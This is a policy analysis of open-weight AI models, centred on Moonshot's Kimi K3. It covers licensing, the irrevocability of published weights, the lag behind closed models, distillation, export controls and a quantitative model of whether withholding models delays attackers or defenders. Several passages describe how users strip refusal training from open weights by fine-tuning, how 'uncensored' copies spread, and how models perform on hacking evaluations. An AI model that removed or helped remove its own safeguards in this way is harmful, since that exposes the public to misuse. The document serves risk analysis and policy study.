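Individuals may be losing the ability to run the largest open-weight models at home. In January Willison expected an earlier Kimi model, a 595-gigabyte download, to run on a pair of $10,000 desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. K3 wouldn't fit on that pair without further compression, which tends to make a model worse. But some good open-weight models are much smaller. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters that was, by its developers' own tests, the best or second-best open-weight model on most programming and agent benchmarks when it came out. Its main weakness was expert-level science. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up less than 190 gigabytes and fit on two H200s, compared with twelve for K3.

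### What the licence allows

The licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell K3 free of charge, subject to a few conditions. Moonshot AI set these out in a text of about a page:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose group has taken more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.
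- Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to people who reach K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

Moonshot's July 2025 licence for its K2 model had only the rule about displaying the name. The new hosting clause matters more because its $20 million threshold is very low for a cloud business. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

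So K3 is less distributed than it first appears. A bank can run it on its own machines for its own staff without asking Moonshot. But most people will never own sixteen H200s, and the larger companies that could host the model for them need Moonshot's permission. A large firm with enough chips to host an open-weight model for others may therefore not have the right to do so.

These conditions protect Moonshot's income. They do very little about misuse, for which the licence asks only that users comply with the law.

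### Why nobody can take the weights back

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights loses every control it would have if it hosted the model. The developer can publish a safer version the next day, but it can't make anyone switch, and the people it worries about most have the least reason to do so.

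A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later if it decides it was being too careful, but it can't withdraw the weights if it discovers a danger after publishing them. However, while the developer waits, everyone who would have used the model well goes without it, and waiting achieves little if somebody else soon publishes an equally capable model.

A published model doesn't become less dangerous as it ages. If it could help someone make a weapon when it was new, it still can three years later, even though newer models are much more capable.

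### Safeguards inside the weights

People who run a downloaded model can omit the classifiers and monitoring that surround a hosted one. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which they can undo with further training.

People often alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" copies. Hundreds of them descend from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Altering most models takes little money or expertise. A model as large as K3 takes more hardware, but only one person has to alter it, because everyone else can download the result.

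Users can also damage the safeguards unintentionally. In their earlier report, Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning for innocent purposes weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into a new model, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The article is right that safeguards are worth including, since refusals stop people who are idly curious or acting on impulse, and a developer gives up very little by adding them. But a closed model's provider can watch for both kinds of attack and cut the attacker off, while someone with an open-weight model can keep trying in private until something works.

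Researchers have therefore looked for protections that survive tampering. Some try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning, and others try to build models that resist retraining. Critics say these methods either damage the model's useful abilities or fail against a persistent attacker. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them.

Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Removing the model's refusals then isn't enough to extract the missing knowledge. An attacker has to train the model on it, which takes suitable data and enough expertise to choose it. However, filtering doesn't stop an attacker who already has the right documents from pasting them into a request. It also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model,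 but the skill of finding flaws in software is hard to separate from the skill of programming, which people want models to have.

### OpenAI's attempt to measure the worst case

If a developer can't rely on refusals, it makes sense to ask what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, as an attacker might, and compared the results with those of other models.

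Zhang reports that the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model from OpenAI on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. Other open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Zhang writes that OpenAI thought releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks. Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI found gpt-oss not "substantially" more dangerous than models that already existed, open or closed. Both accounts can be true if the added risk was small.

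The comparison is fair for a single release, because another model doesn't help an attacker much if they can already download one that is equally good. But if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases in a row could each be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and together amount to a large increase in risk that nobody decided to accept. Özcan and colleagues similarly criticize the test as a "moving target", and add that OpenAI carried it out under its own rules with no outside oversight.

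OpenAI still did more than other companies. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Moonshot's model card for K3 lists dozens of scores in programming, office work and vision, but no test of what the model could do after an attacker had retrained it. OpenAI's reassuring result for a model from the summer of 2025 is very weak evidence about a model that competes with Fable 5.

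Better testing may not resolve whether a model is safe. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A company that hosts its model can manage that uncertainty more easily than one that publishes the weights, because it can monitor how the model is used and respond to problems.

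### What the law can still reach

US export law has mostly not restricted published weights. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule to control the weights of the largest closed models exempted qualifying open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

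One way a government could try to restrict a model like K3 is to order Hugging Face, a website that distributes it, to take down the model or the altered copies that no longer refuse requests. That would make casual downloading harder, but K3's model card also points to ModelScope, a Chinese site beyond the reach of an American order, and people who already had the file could pass it on.

Hosts and cloud companies are a more promising target for regulation, at least for very large models. Few people can run K3 on their own equipment, so most of its users have to go through a company that regulators can find and penalize. A law could require those companies to check their customers, keep the filters on or stop offering a particular model. It would not stop an attacker who had a private cluster or used a host in a country without such a law. It would also be nearly useless for a model that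 runs on a laptop, so a dangerous capability in a small model would be the hardest case to regulate.

The reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world "in minutes". Tech Policy Press quotes his objection, although it favours restricting dangerous models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies have also published an open letter against "premature restrictions". Peng's objection is strong against a ban on possession but weaker against rules for hosts, because many would-be criminals would have to get their computing from legitimate companies.

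Governments can also put pressure on the developer. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods and technology. Listing the developer could make its next model harder to build, but would not affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

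The decision to publish a model's weights is the only one that governs every later use, and a government can control it only for developers in its own territory. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that neither country has a clear mechanism for doing it. For now, the developer alone decides whether to publish. The US government could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, and its voluntary framework for American developers reportedly exempts open-weight models. The Chinese government could have stopped it, and was apparently considering export limits on Chinese models that same month.

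## How long does a restricted capability stay restricted?

Keeping a model closed doesn't stop others from building one like it. By most 2026 estimates, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary largely because testers measured different things and started counting at different points.

### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. To measure it, researchers choose a score that summarises a model's ability, then count the days between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to do so. They repeat this for other levels or dates and average the results.

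The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. The first closed model in the table to beat K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore about five months (153 days) behind when it came out.

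The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared, so an average over release dates alone would be too low. Epoch instead measured the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight leader of the day being measured. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

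Epoch's test for "significantly" is generous to open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

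An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the choice of rule changes the estimate by two months.

### What government testers found

An overall index is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, while eight would usually require more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,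 which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work even at release. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags behind the leading models.

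The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, which suggests that open-weight models were catching up in this field. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

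The US government's testers arrived at a longer lag for DeepSeek. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, had tested V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

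p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

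CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method in July. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared the same model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score from a private company, and found a shorter lag.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
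| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All fields combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated company network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier, and did not express the gap in months. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never exploited a flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. On AISI's simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who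 can keep trying needs only one success, though on a real network the nine failures might alert somebody.

Later estimates fall within the same range. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's combined cyber index. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

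### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included two with unpublished questions. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The gap is smaller in mathematics partly because that test is now too easy to separate strong models, but V4 Pro also did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the other test with unpublished questions.

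A developer can also advertise its best result. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. That claim is compatible with Barry's figure of a six to seven month lag, because a model can score higher on one test and still be well behind across a broader set.

The lag also varies between skills. According to Zhang, Kimi K2.5 set the record for searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026, so there was no lag for that skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

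Trends can mislead for the same reason. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the prediction seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come in coding. On 3 December, Raschka still put the lag at 93 days.

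Nearly all of these estimates also count from the day a developer releases a closed model, although the capability existed before then. Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, which makes the true gap larger than its index shows. For Claude Mythos Preview, the starting date can shift the estimate by two months, because Anthropic announced the model in April but first sold one of that class to the public in June.

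The end date can be uncertain too. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, finds that Chinese developers typically publish a model's weights 10 to 14 days after announcing it. American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish the weights at all.

Even a three-month lag can leave a large difference in ability if the leading closed models improve quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, so that score isn't comparable with the other two.

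For many purposes that difference may not matter. RedMonk argues that the useful question is when open-weight models became good enough. Its standard is the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025, which it considers far more useful than anything before them. Open-weight models met that standard in April 2026 or, on a stricter definition, that summer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The same reasoning applies to misuse, since a criminal whose plan needs only the abilities of a 2025 model does not have to wait for an open-weight model that matches Fable 5.2.

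### The adaptation buffer

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare between a capability first appearing and becoming common. AISI similarly describes the open-weight lag as "preparation time" in which defenders can act before attackers have the capability without safeguards.

The lag is a reasonable first estimate of the buffer, but the buffer will be longer if few people can afford to run the open-weight model when it arrives, and shorter against anyone who can get the capability privately. A spy agency that steals a model's weights won't publish them, so the theft would not show up in any of the measurements above. The open-weight lag therefore measures how long a capability takes to become publicly available, and the most resourceful attackers may have it months earlier.

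### How a capability spreads

Someone who wants a restricted capability can use any substitute that is good enough for the task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several routes to a substitute: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by rival or foreign developers. In the paper's model, each route i succeeds at a constant rate λᵢ. If the routes are independent, their rates add, and the expected wait for a substitute is 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

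Suppose a group would need one year on average to develop the capability itself (a rate of 1 per year) and four years to steal it (a rate of 0.25). With both routes open, the expected wait is 1/1.25 of a year, or a little under ten months. Preventing every theft would add less than two and a half months, while preventing independent development, if anyone could, would lengthen the wait to four years. These numbers are invented, and real routes aren't independent, since stolen code or copied answers can speed up a developer's own research. But the formula shows why closing a slow route achieves little while a faster one stays open.

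Leading companies can independently develop similar capabilities very quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced that it would keep Mythos Preview from the public. That was far too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. When CAISI tested both models with their outer safeguards off, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles but was clearly worse at building complete exploits. OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so the public did not get these abilities freely, but Anthropic was no longer the only company deciding who could have them.

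Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says skill is also the simplest explanation for GLM-5.3, and points out that Z.ai has worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone in the industry. Z.ai's researchers published the first GLM in 2021.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is known to work because companies do it with their own models. RedMonk cites Google's small Gemma models, distilled from Gemini, and Anthropic's Haiku, distilled from Opus. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that competitor's terms of service. It is much less clear whether it breaks copyright law, so American companies mostly complain about breach of contract.

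The argument became diplomatic after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Within a week of the release, he and the treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions and of a ban on American companies using Chinese models. RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, though it says that explanation is widely believed.

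The Decoder thinks K3's weak results in cybersecurity support the accusation. If Moonshot had copied a model whose safeguards block requests for exploits, K3 would have had few examples of exploits to learn from. But a developer that had put less effort into cybersecurity would get the same result. To settle the matter, Anthropic or the government would need to publish more direct evidence, such as records connecting Moonshot to large numbers of suspicious requests.

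Distillation also requires access to the original model. Outsiders could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview while only about fifty organisations had it, but any customer could try to distil Fable 5. Putting a capability on the market therefore lets customers attempt distillation even if the weights never leave the company.

### Theft and resold access

There is much less evidence on these routes. Stable Diffusion and Meta's LLaMA show that weights can leak within days. But Meta had already sent LLaMA to outside researchers, and a frontier company that shares its weights with nobody outside is harder to steal from. A successful thief would avoid the lag and get the model without its outer filters.

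Resold access is less valuable to the buyer because the provider can still close the account. It mainly helps people whom the provider would refuse because of their name or country. OpenAI prohibits approved Daybreak customers from reselling their access, which shows that the company has considered the problem, but the rule is not evidence of how often resale happens.

### Falling costs

A capability becomes cheaper to produce once someone has shown it is possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek-V3's base model scored higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index (133 against 126) with less than a sixth of the training computation. Each year more developers can afford to produce an old capability, even if the newest ones keep getting more expensive.

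A capability also becomes cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Open weights are only part of the reason for such prices. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. V4-Pro was up to 53% cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

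Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. But attackers who can rent a larger machine don't have to wait that long. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

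### What would change the lag

Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's measurement of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet show a lag that long.

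Companies could lengthen the lag further by keeping their best models for internal use, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. The public would then go without those models, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how large the lead was.

The lag could also lengthen if developers stop publishing weights, which they have good commercial reasons to do. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away" (quoted by RedMonk), although Raschka's comparison has since included an open-weight model from Amazon. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot made its licence for K3 stricter than the one for K2. Only a few companies publish models near the frontier, so a change of policy at two or three of them could add months to the lag.

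Government funding can shorten the time a capability stays restricted. China supports its developers through an $8 billion national fund, among other channels, which makes it easier for them to keep giving their models away. Restriction would also end sooner if a major leak occurred or if one of the leading American companies published a frontier model, and either event would have an immediate effect.

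Capabilities would also stay restricted for less time if the closed developers slowed down and the others carried on. How much less depends on how heavily the others rely on distillation, which is disputed. Developers that do their own research would keep catching up, while those that mainly copy the leaders would soon run out of new abilities to copy.

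## Does restriction delay attackers more than defenders?

The open-weight lag is a single figure for the whole public. An intelligence service, a volunteer who maintains free software and a teenager with a grudge won't all wait that long, because some of them can get around a restriction. A restriction helps security only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Commey's model of how people find substitutes also covers this problem, and its main results need only a few lines of algebra.

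### Three groups that want the same model

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman. Defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software and networks, often on small budgets. Opportunists would misuse a capability that was free and easy to get, but can't or won't go to much trouble for it.

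While the developer restricts its model, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λS and defenders at a constant rate λD, so their chance of success in the next month doesn't depend on how long they have already searched. The average wait is one divided by the rate. In Commey's baseline, the rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which makes the average waits about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Defenders are slower in this baseline because they often can't use the adversaries' routes. For example, a hospital can't steal the model's weights.

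These rates are assumptions. Commey calls them illustrative and says nobody has measured how long either group really waits. Results calculated from them show how the argument works, but they are very weak evidence of how large the effect is.

### How restriction can favour the adversary

Suppose a group finds its substitute at time T and keeps it from then on. Access next year matters more than access in twenty years, so the model discounts later time at a rate ρ. The group's discounted time with access is

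∫ e^(−ρt) dt, from t = T to infinity, = e^(−ρT) / ρ

T is random. Averaging e^(−ρT) over all possible values of T, each weighted by its probability density λe^(−λT), gives λ/(λ + ρ). The expected discounted time with access under restriction is therefore

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) increases with λ, because it equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ). So under restriction, adversaries have the capability for longer than defenders do exactly when λS is greater than λD.

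At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the formula gives adversaries 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give everyone 1/0.35, or 2.86. Restriction therefore reduces the adversaries' total by 0.77 and the defenders' by 0.95, which leaves adversaries ahead by about 0.18 of a year, or roughly two months.

This doesn't mean the developer should release the model. Restriction still delays adversaries a lot, and the formula leaves out how much harm or good each group does with the capability.

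### What release adds for each group

An official may care more about a particular date, such as one year from now. Under restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release gives everyone access at once, so it raises the group's chance of having access at that date by the same amount.

| Group | Assumed rate per year | Average wait under restriction | Discounted years with access under restriction | Access that release adds at one year |
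|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | Indefinite | About 0 | Nearly 1 |

The last column is close to what Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call marginal risk, which Zhang explains as how much a model raises risk beyond what is already available to people. Commey extends this by working it out separately for each group and counting the defenders' gain as well. Zhang warns that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish.

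Without the opportunists, the table favours release, because defenders gain more than the sophisticated adversaries, who would probably have had a substitute by then anyway. If each unit of access lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets those adversaries cause, release is better by 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11. But the opportunists gain nearly a whole unit. If together they do more than about 11% as much harm with that unit as the sophisticated adversaries would, restriction is better. A large crowd of unskilled attackers could plausibly do that much harm, and the calculation also leaves out the disadvantage of never being able to recall the weights.

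Commey's own baseline makes release look worse, even without counting the opportunists, because it values the capability at 1.10 for an adversary and 0.95 for a defender. At one year, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, but throughout the first seven months it adds more for adversaries. Release can help adversaries much more than defenders if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, with substitution rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, it adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries.

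How much opportunists gain depends on the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This argument is reasonable for running Kimi K3 privately, but much less so for running a model that fits on a laptop. Refusals also deter some casual users, which Commey counts in favour of publishing weights with safeguards left in, but the uncensored copies on Hugging Face weaken that benefit.

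Commey also compared four complete policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal safeguards. With the baseline values, early access narrowly beat immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, release with safeguards won 43.6% of the time, early access 31.3%, control 18.3% and release with minimal safeguards 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose for the values. Control won 32.3% of the time when he widened the ranges and 7.7% when he narrowed them. The effect of opportunistic misuse is clearer, as control won 2.5% of the cases in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% in the highest.

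### The odds of a useful head start

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model now and the public gets it after τ years. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they deploy a protection before the adversary finds a substitute for the model and before the public release.

Let the defenders finish at a constant rate μ. The chance that neither side has succeeded by time t is e^(−(μ+λS)t), and the chance that the defenders finish in the next instant is μ dt. Adding up those chances from the start of the window to its end gives

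P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

This matches Proposition 5 in Commey's paper. The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

With μ = 2 (an average of six months to deploy a protection), λS = 0.95 and a six-month window, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the window succeeds about 52% of the time. Commey's baseline assumes faster defenders (μ = 2.5), which raises the figure to 60%. Extending the window helps only up to a point, because with μ = 2 even an endless one would succeed just 68% of the time. When defenders are slow and adversaries are quick (μ = 0.5 and λS = 4), a year of exclusive access succeeds only 11% of the time.

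The formula treats all defenders as one representative defender. It also assumes that the protection works and that no selected partner leaks the model.

### What Glasswing found, and how much got fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a real test. By 22 May, about six weeks after launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

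The update gave no total for the flaws partners had fixed. Anthropic publishes better figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos Preview and other Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, more than half of them without an outside review, and to Anthropic's knowledge had patched 629 of the reported flaws (12%).

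Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write, test and release a patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Companies working on their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Over several months, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them by then. So having enough people to fix the code seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

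Critics think the programme also made that shortage worse. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. By November he could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The dashboard's figure for the same date was 629, and Anthropic had not answered the magazine's request for comment. The article also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of the first 34 Anthropic reports he analysed described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as low severity.

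Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, but his criticism about severity is well supported because it uses the maintainers' own ratings. His fix rate of less than 1% is too harsh a measure because it counts all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has checked yet.

Two rough estimates show how uncertain μ is. In May, Anthropic said that a high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average. That would make μ about 26 a year, and a six-month window would work 96% of the time. If maintainers had received all 5,087 reports on the day of the April announcement, a 12% patch rate by November would imply a μ of about 0.23, and the window would work 9% of the time. The first estimate is too high because the average presumably leaves out bugs nobody has patched, and the second is too low because many of the reports arrived much later. Neither includes the time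 users take to install a patch.

Attackers have exploited only a tiny share of the new flaws. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose by 10%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) counts roughly 95,000 flaws disclosed over most of the year, of which about 200 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. This could mean that defenders are fixing flaws before attackers can use them, but it could equally mean that most of the flaws AI finds aren't worth an attacker's time, or that the attacks will come later, since exploitation often follows disclosure by months or years.

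A patch also helps attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one group of attackers uses an AI agent to build exploits from patches without human help. Installing patches slowly is therefore more dangerous than it used to be. Researchers also increasingly find the same bugs independently. Hackaday quotes the developers of OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote machines, who have seen this in "a number of cases" with flaws that AI tools had already found, and who now plan more frequent releases. If researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably can too, so keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less time to fix it.

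Restriction has also delayed some defenders. Independent researchers find many software flaws and report them to the makers, often for a reward. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing, notes that these researchers could use only public models, not Mythos. At the time, Mythos Preview could solve 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and it did much better than every public model in independent tests.

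### Can smaller open models find the same flaws?

If freely available models could do everything that Mythos does, both λS and λD would be very high and restriction would delay hardly anyone. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist at the security company AISLE, came close to claiming that such models match Mythos at finding flaws. He tested small open-weight models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, and reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they recovered much of the same analysis. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, all eight models detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

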